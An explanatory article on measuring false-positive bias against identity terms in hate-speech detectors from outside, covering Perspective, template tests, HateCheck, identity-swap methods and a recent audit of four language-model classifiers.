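# Bias audits of hate-speech detectors: measuring false positives on identity terms without access to the model's internals

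## What a false positive on an identity term is, and what an outside auditor can see

A hate-speech detector is a computer model that classifies text as hateful or not, or as toxic, a looser category that also covers plain rudeness. Newspapers use detectors on reader comments, social media companies use them on posts, and AI developers use them to filter the text they train new models on. Detectors miss some hateful text and flag some harmless text. Some of the harmless text they flag contains an identity term, a word such as "gay", "Muslim" or "woman" that names a social group. A bias audit measures how often a detector wrongly flags such text and whether it does so more for some groups than for others. Many would-be auditors do not work for the company that built the detector, and can only send it text and read what it returns.

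In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective, a free service that gives a comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017) that early models gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. They called this false positive bias, and research on the problem started largely from that example. People outside the company found the same thing by typing in sentences. Fortune (2017) reported that the technology site Engadget had found that "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch later tried 198 phrases in English, French and German. It reported in *Automated moderation tool from Google* that "As a French man, I agree with the previous comment" scored 3%, while phrases with "as a Black person" or "as a gay" scored much higher than their equivalents.

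### Where the error comes from

Jigsaw had done the usual checks before users found the false positives. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a page from a company course on machine learning, says that the model did well on its test data and that the team had also audited the human raters' labels. High overall accuracy can hide these errors. In the data that Dixon and colleagues describe, 0.5% of comments contained the word "gay", so a model could get every one of them wrong and lose only half a percentage point of overall accuracy.

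Word counts in the training data explain these false positives. Dixon and colleagues used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that human raters had marked toxic or non-toxic. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments, six times its frequency in comments overall. A model trained on such data can reduce its errors by treating the word as a sign of toxicity. Because the data contains few harmless uses of the word, training doesn't force the model to learn the difference between an insult and a self-description.

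The imbalance varied a lot between terms. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as overall and "muslim" twice as common, but "black" was only slightly over-represented, and "bisexual" was rarer in toxic comments than elsewhere. According to the Google course, most comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were labeled toxic, which is hard to reconcile with the published counts. About 9.6% of the comments in the held-out test set were toxic. If the rate was similar in the training comments, roughly 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic, but only about 19% of those containing "muslim" and 11% of those containing "black". The course may be describing a different training set.

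Word counts alone could only suggest the cause, so Dixon and colleagues also ran an experiment. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the over-represented terms harmlessly, then retrained the model. On a set of artificial test sentences, the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate, added together, shrank by about 29%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages did not shrink the total at all. The imbalance was therefore a cause of the gap, though most of the gap remained after the change.

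Newer systems still have this problem. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) says the company's moderation models may be biased with respect to demographic attributes, and gives the same reason, bias in the training data. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, includes a harmless sentence whose author calls coming out to their parents hard but freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged it, but Gemma-2-9B did not. One sentence cannot establish a rate, but it shows that the error still occurs in models of a quite different design.

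### From an output to a decision

Detectors differ in what they return. Perspective returns scores, while OpenAI's moderation service returns a yes-or-no flag for the whole text, plus a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories, including hate. Microsoft's *Harm categories* describes a severity scale from 0 to 7. Llama Guard and similar open models return "safe" or "unsafe", or "yes" or "no". A general language model can also be prompted to detect hate speech. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents models that classify text under whatever policy the developer writes, so the definition of hate is part of the input.

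A detector flags a text when its score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. Slides from a Jigsaw talk, which the conference series Data Council has put online, give a naively trained model's scores for three harmless sentences. An announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival was opening that day scored 0.82, a statement that being transgender is independent of sexual orientation scored 0.52, and a one-line definition of "Muslim" scored 0.46.

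With a threshold of 0.4, all three are false positives. At 0.5 two of them are, and at 0.8 only the film festival is. At 0.9 there are none, so the problem seems to have gone away, although the model is the same. Raising the threshold also lets through hateful comments with middling scores.

The customer usually sets the threshold. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a manual page for a comment system that used Perspective, gives a default of 0.8. If a comment exceeded the threshold, the commenter got a warning and a chance to rewrite it, and if it still exceeded the threshold, it went to a moderator. According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a critical review of how 241 papers used or studied the service, researchers have often used 0.7, frequently without reporting it. They also warn that a Perspective score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers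 would object, or that the comment is twice as bad as one at 0.4. A false positive rate therefore applies to a detector only at a particular threshold, and is hard to interpret if a report leaves the threshold out.

Microsoft's severity scale puts positive descriptions of identity groups at level 2, above neutral uses of the same terms. According to Microsoft, the default filter for text models in its catalogue acts only at medium severity or higher, so praise for a group should pass. A customer who filtered everything from level 2 up would block that praise, and the detector would be working as documented. An auditor would still be right to count this as a false positive, because the auditor is judging whether the text is harmful.

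Dixon and colleagues distinguish bias in a model from unfairness in its use. In their example, a model gives comments containing the word "gay" scores that are too high. If a website deletes every comment above the threshold, this error makes it harder to discuss anything involving gay people. If the website holds all comments for review and uses the score to decide which to read first, comments with the word may appear sooner, which puts people who wrote other comments at a disadvantage.

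### The false positive rate

To call a flag wrong, an auditor needs something to check it against. That is the reference label: a judgement, usually a person's, that the text is or is not hateful. Output and label together allow four outcomes. A hateful text that the detector flags is a true positive, and one that it misses is a false negative. A harmless text that it leaves alone is a true negative, and one that it flags is a false positive. For a group *g*, the false positive rate is

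FPR(*g*) = harmless texts about *g* that the detector flags ÷ all harmless texts about *g*

The counts below are invented. They describe one detector, at one threshold, on 1,000 texts about each of two groups.

| | Texts about group A | Texts about group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, flagged (false positives) | 80 | 12 |
| Harmless, not flagged (true negatives) | 720 | 388 |
| Hateful, flagged (true positives) | 180 | 540 |
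| Hateful, not flagged (false negatives) | 20 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 80 ÷ 800 = 10% | 12 ÷ 400 = 3% |

The detector is more than three times as likely to flag a harmless text about group A as a harmless text about group B. Most other summaries of the same counts don't show this difference. Accuracy is similar, at 90% for A and 92.8% for B, and the detector misses 10% of the hateful texts about each group. An auditor who only counted flags would think the detector treated B worse, since it flags 55% of the texts about B and 26% of those about A. But B's rate is higher only because a larger share of the texts about B are hateful.

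Published figures can easily lead to that last confusion. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of training-data filters and guard models, found that Qwen3Guard flagged 43.6% of mentions of cisgender people and Llama-Guard flagged 21.5%. These are shares of all mentions, including hateful ones, so nobody can tell how much of the 43.6% is error without reference labels.

### Naming a group, belonging to it, writing in its dialect

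A detector can be biased against a group in at least three ways, and discussions of, for example, "bias against Black users" often don't distinguish between them. It may flag harmless text that mentions the group, harmless text written by members of the group on any subject, or harmless text in a dialect associated with the group, such as African-American English, even when the text names no group.

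The film festival announcement belongs to the first kind, since a straight journalist could have written it. VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity* gives an example of the second. It relays a report that engineers at Meta found in 2019 that an Instagram moderation algorithm was 50% more likely to ban Black users than white ones. That figure compares users by race, but doesn't show what they had written or whether the bans were mistaken. On dialect, *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, cites earlier work in which detectors misclassified African-American English, and points out that such errors exclude its speakers from the conversation.

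The subject here is the first kind, text that mentions a group. It overlaps with the second when people write about themselves, as in "I am a gay man." But a detector could pass every test on mentions and still do badly on dialect, so a good result on one is no evidence about the other.

Identity terms are also a practical choice because an auditor always has a comment's words but often lacks data on who wrote it. Dixon and colleagues start from the broad idea that a model is biased if it performs better for some demographic groups than for others. They narrow this to comments *about* some groups, and then to comments that contain particular identity terms. However, a text can be about a group without using any word on the auditor's list, and a word on the list may have nothing to do with a group. "Black" is also a colour, and OpenAI's synthetic training examples include sentences about a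 "black blanket" so that its model learns the difference.

### What an auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes the kinds of access an auditor might have. With query access (black-box access), the auditor sends inputs and analyses the outputs. With access to internals (white-box access), the auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), activations (the values it computes while processing an input) and gradients (how the output would shift if an input or weight changed slightly), and can train the model further. Various forms of grey-box access fall between these two, for instance seeing the probabilities behind a language model's choice of words. Access to development records (outside-the-box access) covers training data, documentation, code and the developer's own tests.

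Having one of these kinds of access does not give an auditor the others. Anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard and inspect its weights, but the download does not include the training data. Jigsaw's finding about the word "gay" came from development records. The team counted words in the training comments, which requires access to the comments but not to the weights.

An auditor can calculate a detector's false positive rate from its output and the reference label for each text, without seeing its weights, activations or gradients. An engineer at the company with full access to the model would measure the rate the same way, by running labelled texts through the detector and counting how many harmless ones it flags. Casper and colleagues argue that query access is generally too weak for rigorous audits, but their own overview lists test sets among the methods for which queries suffice. The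 auditor can calculate the rate at any threshold if the service returns scores, but only at the provider's setting if it returns just "yes" or "no".

So an outside auditor can compute the false positive rate with query access alone. How meaningful that rate is depends on several other things, some of which are difficult for insiders too.

An auditor has to choose the texts first, because a false positive rate always describes a detector on a particular collection of texts. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four prompted language models and found that apparent gaps in false positives between groups largely vanished once every group appeared in identical sentences. The gaps came from reclaimed slurs, insults that members of a group have taken over for their own use, which the test suite contained for only some of the groups. Over-flagging those slurs is a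 real error that matters to the people who use them, but it is a different error from flagging any mention of the group, and a single rate per group mixes the two. In their 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues state more generally that comparing groups on ordinary datasets assumes that no group's texts contain many more borderline cases than another's.

The same comparison also depends on the reference labels being right. People disagree about what is hateful, and even a single provider can work with two definitions. Perspective's public definition required a comment to be rude *and* likely to make people leave, but Hartmann and colleagues note in their 2026 review that its instructions to raters required only one of the two. The comparison also needs enough texts. If the table above had included 40 harmless texts about group B instead of 400, a false positive rate of 3% would have meant about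 one wrongly flagged text.

Explaining the error is harder than counting it. The 2026 review calls the disparities in Perspective "measurable but not explicable" from outside, because Jigsaw did not document who labelled the training data, what they were told or which texts they saw. An outsider can show that a detector scores text too high when it contains a particular word, and may suspect that the cause is a training set like the one Dixon and colleagues described, but cannot confirm this with queries alone.

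The detector an auditor tests may differ from the one a platform's users encounter. A platform can set its own threshold, add its own rules or have people review flagged content. The model can also change over time. OpenAI tells developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and that policies built on its scores may need recalibration. Perspective will shut down entirely. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, after which outsiders will no longer be able to test it.

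## Controlled tests: the same sentence with different identity terms

An auditor who suspects that a detector reacts to the word "gay" can send it a sentence containing that word, change only the word and send the sentence again. As long as the detector gives identical texts identical scores, any difference between the two results comes from the word. This test requires only query access. The auditor can write the sentences, as in a template test, or swap identity terms in sentences that other people wrote.

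### Template tests

Dixon and colleagues used a template test to compare Jigsaw's original Wikipedia model with the rebalanced one. They wrote short harmless phrases, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything", and toxic ones, such as "I hate all [identity]". Filling in 51 identity terms gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Nobody had to rate the sentences, because each takes its reference label from its template. Every term appears in the same phrases, so a higher false positive rate for "gay" than for "Canadian" can't result from differences in the surrounding text, as it could with real comments.

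They measured the false positive rate for each term and added up the distances from the overall rate:

False positive equality difference = Σ<sub>t</sub> |FPR − FPR<sub>t</sub>|

Here FPR is the rate on all the harmless template sentences and FPR<sub>t</sub> is the rate on those containing term *t*. A sum of zero would mean that every term had the same rate. The measure needs a threshold. For each model they chose the one at which, on ordinary Wikipedia comments, the share of harmless comments it flagged equalled the share of toxic comments it missed. (They also proposed a measure that needs no threshold, pinned AUC.)

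The sum was 74.13 for the original model, 77.72 for the control model trained with randomly chosen extra passages, and 52.94 for the rebalanced model. The same sum for missed toxic sentences also fell, from 36.73 to 30.73, so rebalancing did not make the misses more uneven.

These totals are presumably sums over the ten times Dixon and colleagues trained each model, since each of the 51 terms can add at most 1 and a single model therefore cannot exceed 51. If so, a term's rate was on average about 15 percentage points away from the overall rate in the original model, and about 10 points away in the rebalanced one. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, got 7.69 for a single model trained on Wikipedia comments, which fits this explanation because it is roughly a tenth of 74.13. Still, only the comparison between the three totals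 is safe to use.

Even in a correctly scaled sum, a term that the detector wrongly flags unusually rarely counts the same as one that it wrongly flags unusually often. A list with twice as many terms also gives roughly twice the sum. Identifying which groups fare badly requires the individual rates.

The wording of the templates also affects the result, and this is a more serious problem. Seshadri and colleagues took five templates from a later version of Jigsaw's test and wrote 43 rewordings that kept the meaning. For example, "[name] is a [adjective] [identity]" became "[name] can be described as a [adjective] [identity]". With the same detector, the false positive sum fell by about 25%, from 7.69 to 5.78, and the sum for missed toxic sentences more than doubled, from 1.22 to 2.77. Rewording alone thus changed the false positive sum by nearly as much as the 29% improvement that Dixon and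 colleagues got from rebalancing the training data. Their comparison is still valid because all three of their models were tested on the same sentences, but a single figure for a single detector means much less.

The sum also varied widely across the five original templates: it was 1.96 on one and 19.2 on the one that begins "You are". The aggregate mostly reflected neither of these, since about 72,000 of the 75,700 sentences came from the single pattern "[name] is a [adjective] [identity]", so a template test can contain tens of thousands of sentences but cover only a few ways of phrasing them.

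### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a more varied set of tests that includes harmless sentences closely resembling hateful ones. The researchers decided what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 British, German and American NGOs that work on online hate. Several interviewees worried about detectors flagging people who quote hateful remarks to object to them. The researchers kept 29 of 59 candidate tests and left out those for types of content, such as humour, where people disagree about what is hateful.

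Eighteen of the tests cover kinds of hateful text and eleven cover harmless text. The harmless cases are minimally changed versions of hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" for "I hate immigrants". The researchers created most cases by filling in templates for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

Dixon and colleagues relied on their templates for the labels, but Röttger and colleagues had people check theirs. Ten trained annotators took part, and five of them judged each of the 3,901 cases. Their agreement on Fleiss' kappa was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For 22 cases, fewer than four of the five annotators agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed these and every other case from the same templates, which left 3,728 cases, 1,165 of them harmless.

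The suite was run on four detectors in December 2020 and January 2021. Two were copies of BERT, a language model from Google, each trained further on a different collection of labelled tweets. The other two were commercial: Perspective, using its "identity attack" score with a threshold of 0.5, and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of cases that each detector flagged. In every row but the last, a flag is a false positive.

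| Type of case | Cases | BERT, first tweet set | BERT, second tweet set | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statement about a group | 126 | 79.4 | 41.3 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Positive statement about a group | 189 | 78.3 | 47.1 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Negated hate ("No [identity] deserves to die") | 133 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 96.2 | 3.8 |
| Objection that quotes hate | 173 | 73.4 | 67.1 | 84.4 | 20.2 |
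| Objection that refers to hate directly | 141 | 70.9 | 70.2 | 81.6 | 20.6 |
| Reclaimed slur | 81 | 60.5 | 66.7 | 71.6 | 81.5 |
| All harmless cases | 1,165 | 64.0 | 51.5 | 51.8 | 13.4 |
| All hateful cases | 2,563 | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |

Three of the four detectors did badly on harmless text. Perspective flagged 16% of neutral statements such as "We are a group of [identity]", 46% of positive ones such as "[identity] are great", and nearly all statements that negated hate. The same seven groups appear in each of these tests, so the identity term alone cannot explain the different rates, and its effect depends on the words around it. SiftNinja flagged none of the neutral or positive statements, but it also missed 91% of the hateful cases, so its lack of false positives on those statements is not good evidence that it can tell harmless text from hate.

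These percentages don't estimate how often the detectors made mistakes on a real website, because Röttger and colleagues chose harmless cases that they expected would be difficult for detectors. They also warn against reading too much into good results, since passing a test shows only that a detector lacks one particular weakness.

HateCheck can also compare groups, because the same templates exist for all seven. The published comparison uses accuracy over hateful and harmless cases together. The first BERT model classified 35% of the cases about women correctly, and roughly 70% of those about each of the other groups. Perspective scored about 80% for every group, but this shows very little about whether its false positives were evenly spread, because 325 of the 421 cases for each group are hateful. A detector that flagged everything would score 77% for every group.

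The suite is also limited to seven groups that are frequent targets of hate, with no matching sentences about men, straight people or Christians. An auditor can use it to compare a detector's errors on sentences about Muslims and immigrants, but not on sentences about gay and straight people. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the suite to ten other languages, but leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent.

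More recent template tests cover many more groups. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) combined 125 groups with lists of phrases to make over 1.3 million sentences, and ran them through seven systems: Perspective, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and four general language models. Of these sentences, 958,500 were hateful. Their average score ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service, so the systems differ in how readily they give high scores. Only sentences that aren't hateful can reveal false positives, so the researchers also included 60,000 neutral and 318,750 positive ones.

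Their group names included slurs as well as neutral terms, and some of the positive sentences had the form "All [slur] are great people." According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where the two researchers work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated the slurs as harmful even in positive sentences, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. It is hard to say which behaviour is wrong, because a template can only set the correct label in advance if people would agree with it, and many readers would object to a positive sentence that contains a slur. The researchers were still working on a comparison with human judgements.

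### Identity swaps

Templates are short and artificial, but an identity swap can start from any text that contains an identity term, including a real comment. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) proposed a measure for such swaps. In its example, a toxicity model gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. The same sentence scored 0.46 with "Muslim", 0.28 with "Jewish" and 0.04 with "Christian".

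For a text *x*, they replace its identity term with each of the other terms on a list, which gives a set of altered texts *x′*. The counterfactual score gap is the average size of the change in the detector's score *f*:

Gap(*x*) = average over *x′* of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)|

A dataset's gap is the average gap across all its texts that contain a listed term. With only the five terms above, the gap for "Some people are gay" is the average of 0.96, 0.52, 0.70 and 0.94, or 0.78. The gap for "Some people are Christian" is about 0.41, even though its score of 0.04 is reasonable. The measure ignores direction, so a large gap shows that the terms affect the score, but not which group's terms get higher scores.

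Garg and colleagues measured the gap on internet forum comments using 35 identity terms. They kept only comments of about ten words or fewer, because swapping terms in longer texts more often produces nonsense. The average gap was 0.14 on harmless comments, 0.24 on toxic comments, and 0.18 on harmless template sentences.

Swapping identity terms is useful to an outside auditor because it requires no reference labels. The auditor only has to judge whether both versions of a comment deserve the same verdict, not whether the comment is hateful. If both do and the detector flags only one, one of the verdicts is wrong. Without a label, though, the auditor can't tell whether the detector wrongly flagged one version or wrongly passed the other.

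Equal scores are even less informative than different ones. Garg and colleagues trained one model with a single placeholder in place of every identity term on their list, so it could not tell the terms apart. It gave both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.61. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would flag both sentences, but a swap test would find no problem. The false positive rate would reveal the problem, but measuring it requires knowing that the sentences are harmless.

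Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, developed a related set of measures. They took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources, picked a pronoun in each comment, and replaced it with the names of a number of controversial public figures. Starting from pronouns means that the comments are not ones people wrote about those particular figures. Their measures answer different questions:

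- Score sensitivity is the average change in score when a given name goes in. It keeps its sign, so it shows which names push scores up and which push them down.
- Score deviation and score range describe how much the scores for one sentence vary across all the names, using the standard deviation and the difference between the highest and lowest score.
- Label distance compares the set of sentences that the detector flags before the change with the set it flags afterwards. It is 1 minus the number of sentences in both sets divided by the number in either set.

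For a toxicity model, the average effects were small. Some names raised the score by a little over 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. For a typical sentence, the gap between the highest and lowest scores across names was a little over 0.10. But the label distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues take this to mean that changing a name could reverse the verdict on roughly 10 to 40% of the sentences the model labelled toxic. A small change in score can change the label of a text close to the threshold, so an auditor who reports only average score changes may understate the effect on users. Prabhakaran and colleagues also found that names made more difference in sentences with low toxicity scores than in those with high ones, so harmless text is more affected.

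These figures are for people's names and don't apply to identity terms, but the same method can be used for them. *Automated Ableism* (2023) used it to test sentiment and toxicity models with disability terms, and found that all the models were highly sensitive to those terms.

### When the two versions deserve different verdicts

A swap test relies on the assumption that changing the term does not change how hateful the text is. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that this is plainly false for "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi". The assumption also fails for identity terms, in several less obvious ways.

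Insults are often specific to a group, so changing the identity term can change whether a sentence is hateful. "That's so gay" is a familiar insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a detector that scores the first higher may be right. Stereotypes cause the same difficulty. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, give the example of a post that tells Mexicans to go back to their countries and describes those countries with an obscenity. Replacing "Mexicans" with "Hispanics" leaves the post hateful, but replacing it with "women" makes it close to meaningless. A swap can also make a harmless phrase hateful, as when "black power", a civil rights slogan, becomes "white power", a racist one.

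Reclaimed slurs are even harder to test this way, because most other groups have no equivalent word to swap in. If a gay man uses an anti-gay slur for himself and his friends, replacing it with "Christian" removes the slur, which is what makes the text hard to classify.

Some identity terms are also ordinary words, so a program that swaps every match will turn "a straight road" into "a gay road" and "a black coat" into "a Muslim coat". *TIDE* (Klu and Sethi, 2023) provides a lexicon of more than 15,000 identity terms and variants, and marks which ones also have meanings unrelated to identity. Klu and Sethi also tested rules for skipping those other uses, such as checking whether the word describes a person. The rules missed so many real identity terms that overall performance dropped, and they concluded that simple word matching was the most practical method. An auditor with a few hundred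 sentences can read the swaps and discard the absurd ones, but some will remain in a set of a million.

A sentence may contain more than one sign of identity. Garg and colleagues mention "Christians go to church", whose natural counterpart is "Jews go to temple". Swapping only the first word gives "Jews go to church", which is harmless but odd, and the oddness may affect a detector's score.

None of the ways to reduce these problems is fully satisfactory. Garg and colleagues concentrate on harmless comments, arguing that a comment that is insulting only when it names a particular group is more likely to be labelled toxic already. This seems sensible, and measuring false positives requires harmless text anyway. But it brings back the need for reference labels, which swaps were supposed to avoid. It also misses cases like "black power", as Garg and colleagues acknowledge.

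They also trained a model to give nearly equal scores to all versions of a text. It missed 83 toxic comments that the original model had caught, and in 27 of those, one of the authors judged that the swapped versions did not deserve the same verdict. An auditor who demands equal scores for every version may be asking for a detector that misses group-specific abuse.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues choose the swaps with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They use it to calculate how probable each sentence is, and keep only the swaps that are at least as probable as the original. A sentence repeating a stereotype about Muslims should become less probable with another group in it, so the filter should discard that swap. They tried this on about two million posts from the social network Gab, using 77 terms. In 2.9% of the posts, the original term was the most probable of all. Three annotators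 saw 500 such posts with the term blanked out and picked the right one from four options 75% of the time, against 25% for guessing, so the method does find sentences that are about one particular group.

The filter is less good at picking acceptable swaps. Given two candidates, the annotators, who also co-wrote the paper, agreed with its choice 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Newer language models would probably do better, and *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used one to write the swaps. The model produced 15,175 altered posts when it could choose any replacement term and 21,562 when it had to use a fixed list. The fixed list gives the auditor more control over which groups the test compares. If the model chooses, its associations between groups and contexts influence what the audit can find.

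### Identity control with current language models

HateCheck's shared templates avoid most of these difficulties because people have checked that each version has the same label. Wang and Song used the templates in September 2026 to test four language models that researchers and platforms can query: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They asked each model for a label, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a short reason.

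All four did well overall, with balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hateful cases and the accuracy on harmless ones) between 0.953 and 0.966 on the full suite. The detectors of 2020 scored far lower. MiniMax had the most trouble with people quoting hate to object to it, and wrongly flagged 27 of those 173 cases (15.6%). Perspective had flagged 84.4% of them.

To compare groups, Wang and Song kept the 421 templates that exist in identical form for all seven, of which 325 are hateful and 96 harmless. For each group *g* they calculated an excess error:

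Δ<sub>g</sub> = (1/|T|) Σ<sub>t</sub> ( e<sub>tg</sub> − (1/6) Σ<sub>h≠g</sub> e<sub>th</sub> )

Here *T* is the set of templates, and e<sub>tg</sub> is 1 if the model gets template *t* wrong for group *g* and 0 otherwise. For each template, the formula subtracts the average error for the other six groups from the group's own error, then averages these differences over all templates. If a model wrongly flags "We are a group of [identity]" for Black people and for nobody else, that template adds 1 to the total for Black people and −1/6 to the total for each other group. If the model flags the sentence for all seven groups, the template adds 0 to every total.

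Harmless templates give the excess false positive rate, and hateful templates give the excess rate of missed hate. The table shows selected results in percentage points, with 95% intervals that Wang and Song obtained by repeatedly resampling the templates.

| Model | Group | Excess false positives | Excess missed hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Women | 0.0 [0.0, 0.0] | +4.4 [2.3, 6.6] |
| GLM | Women | −1.2 [−2.3, −0.3] | +1.6 [0.4, 3.1] |
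| GLM | Black people | +3.6 [0.2, 7.8] | −0.2 [−0.5, 0.1] |
| Hy4 | Women | −0.3 [−0.9, 0.0] | +8.3 [5.4, 11.2] |
| Hy4 | Immigrants | −0.3 [−0.9, 0.0] | +2.9 [1.0, 5.1] |
| MiniMax | Women | +1.4 [−0.5, 4.2] | +0.6 [−0.1, 1.5] |
| MiniMax | Immigrants | +2.6 [0.0, 6.1] | −0.2 [−0.4, 0.0] |

GLM had the largest apparent gap in false positives. On the full suite, it wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. But eight of the 13 false positives for Black people were reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes for only some groups. On the shared templates, the gap was 3.6 points.

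Wang and Song conclude that such gaps largely vanish on identical sentences. This seems right for most groups and models, but GLM's gap for Black people shrank by only roughly half. Wang and Song suggest that reclaimed slurs explain the remaining gap too, but this can't be correct, since none of the shared templates contains one. The interval for the remaining gap only just excludes zero, and there is little data behind it, because GLM made at most five false positives about Black people outside the reclaimed slurs.

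With only 96 harmless templates, one wrongly flagged sentence moves a group's rate by about one percentage point, so the test could easily miss small gaps. The interval of [0.0, 0.0] for DeepSeek and women doesn't rule out a difference on other sentences. If a model's verdicts don't differ between groups on any of the 96 sentences, resampling those sentences will never produce a difference. The harmless templates also include negated hate and objections to hate. HateCheck has only 45 neutral and positive statements per group, and these come closest to the simple mentions of identity terms that first prompted research on the problem.

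The formula compares each group only with the other six, so it would miss a gap that affects all seven equally. The 2018 model that scored "gay" at 0.98 and "straight" at 0.02 could pass this part of the test if it scored sentences about the other six groups as badly as those about gay people. The low overall error rates make that unlikely here, but in general a small excess doesn't mean few false positives. Another reason for caution about the good scores is that HateCheck has been public for years, and current language models may have seen its sentences in training.

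### Missed hate against women, and the reasons the models gave

The differences in missed hate persisted. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. Changing only the group changed Hy4's classification of 10.5% of the hateful templates, compared with 0.9% for MiniMax. These false negatives matter for an audit of false positives because a detector that is less likely to flag any statement about women, hateful or not, will have few false positives for women. If the audit compared only false positive rates, this would look like good treatment.

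Wang and Song then compared the reasons the models gave for different verdicts on the same template. Hy4 did not flag "I really can't stand women like you", and its reason described a "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". It did flag the sentence when "trans people" replaced "women", and its reason mentioned strong aversion toward transgender people as a group. Wang and Song counted such cases by searching the reasons for set phrases. A template counted if the reason for the miss denied that a group was the target or described the matter as personal, while the reason for at least one correct verdict on another group referred to protected status. Hy4 missed 30 templates only for women or for women and some other groups, and 22 of them met these criteria. The same was true of 9 of DeepSeek's 16 such templates, 4 of GLM's 6, and neither of MiniMax's 2.

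The stated reasons are suggestive, but they are not evidence of what went on inside the models. Wang and Song acknowledge that a language model's explanation often fails to match the process that produced its answer, and they treat the reasons as the model's stated criteria. Even on that reading, some of the contrast is expected. A model that has just labelled a sentence about women "non-hateful" has to give some reason, and an obvious one is that the sentence doesn't target a group.

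In a follow-up experiment, Wang and Song tested one possible explanation, that the prompt had not made clear what counts as hate speech. They added HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex among the protected characteristics. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but both changes were small enough to be chance. The definition clearly affected the results for immigrants, for whom Hy4's excess rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. It lists national or ethnic origin but does not mention immigrants by name, and Hy4 now missed 13 statements it had caught before, giving as its reason that immigrants were not on the list. This matters to auditors of prompted language models because changing the wording of the policy can shift errors from one group to another.

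All four models also got the same 26 cases wrong, where Wang and Song would have expected about three by chance. In 24 of these, the models flagged abuse of an individual or of a group without protected status, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels such text non-hateful because it doesn't target anyone for belonging to a protected group, so flagging it counts as a false positive. A platform that wants to remove all personal abuse would still want it flagged.

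The four models all come from Chinese developers, and the test used one basic prompt and English sentences, so its results may not apply to other models. The method is easy to apply to other models because it needs only query access and a public set of sentences.

### From the effect of a word to a rate

Controlled sentences let an outside auditor measure the causal effect of a word, which is otherwise hard to do. If a detector flags "I live with two Muslims" but not "I live with two Canadians", the identity term caused the flag. But this shows the term's effect only in that sentence. Hartmann and colleagues swapped identity terms in both Dixon's templates and real posts, and found that a term's effect varied more in the real posts, where the surrounding words differ more.

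To get from effects to the false positive rate on a real website, an auditor also has to know what people write there. The overall rate for a group is a weighted average:

FPR(*g*) = Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub>(*g*) × FPR<sub>k</sub>(*g*)

Here *k* is a kind of harmless text, such as neutral statements or objections to hate, and w<sub>k</sub>(*g*) is that kind's share of all harmless texts about group *g*. A template test can estimate FPR<sub>k</sub>(*g*), at least for the wordings it includes. It doesn't measure the weights w<sub>k</sub>(*g*), because the auditor decides how many templates of each kind to write.

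The weights can matter more than anything else in the formula. In HateCheck's 2020 results, Perspective flagged 15.9% of neutral statements and 84.4% of objections that quote hate. If those rates held on a website where 90% of the harmless comments about a group were neutral statements and 10% were such objections, the false positive rate would be about 23%. If the two kinds were equally common, it would be about 50%.

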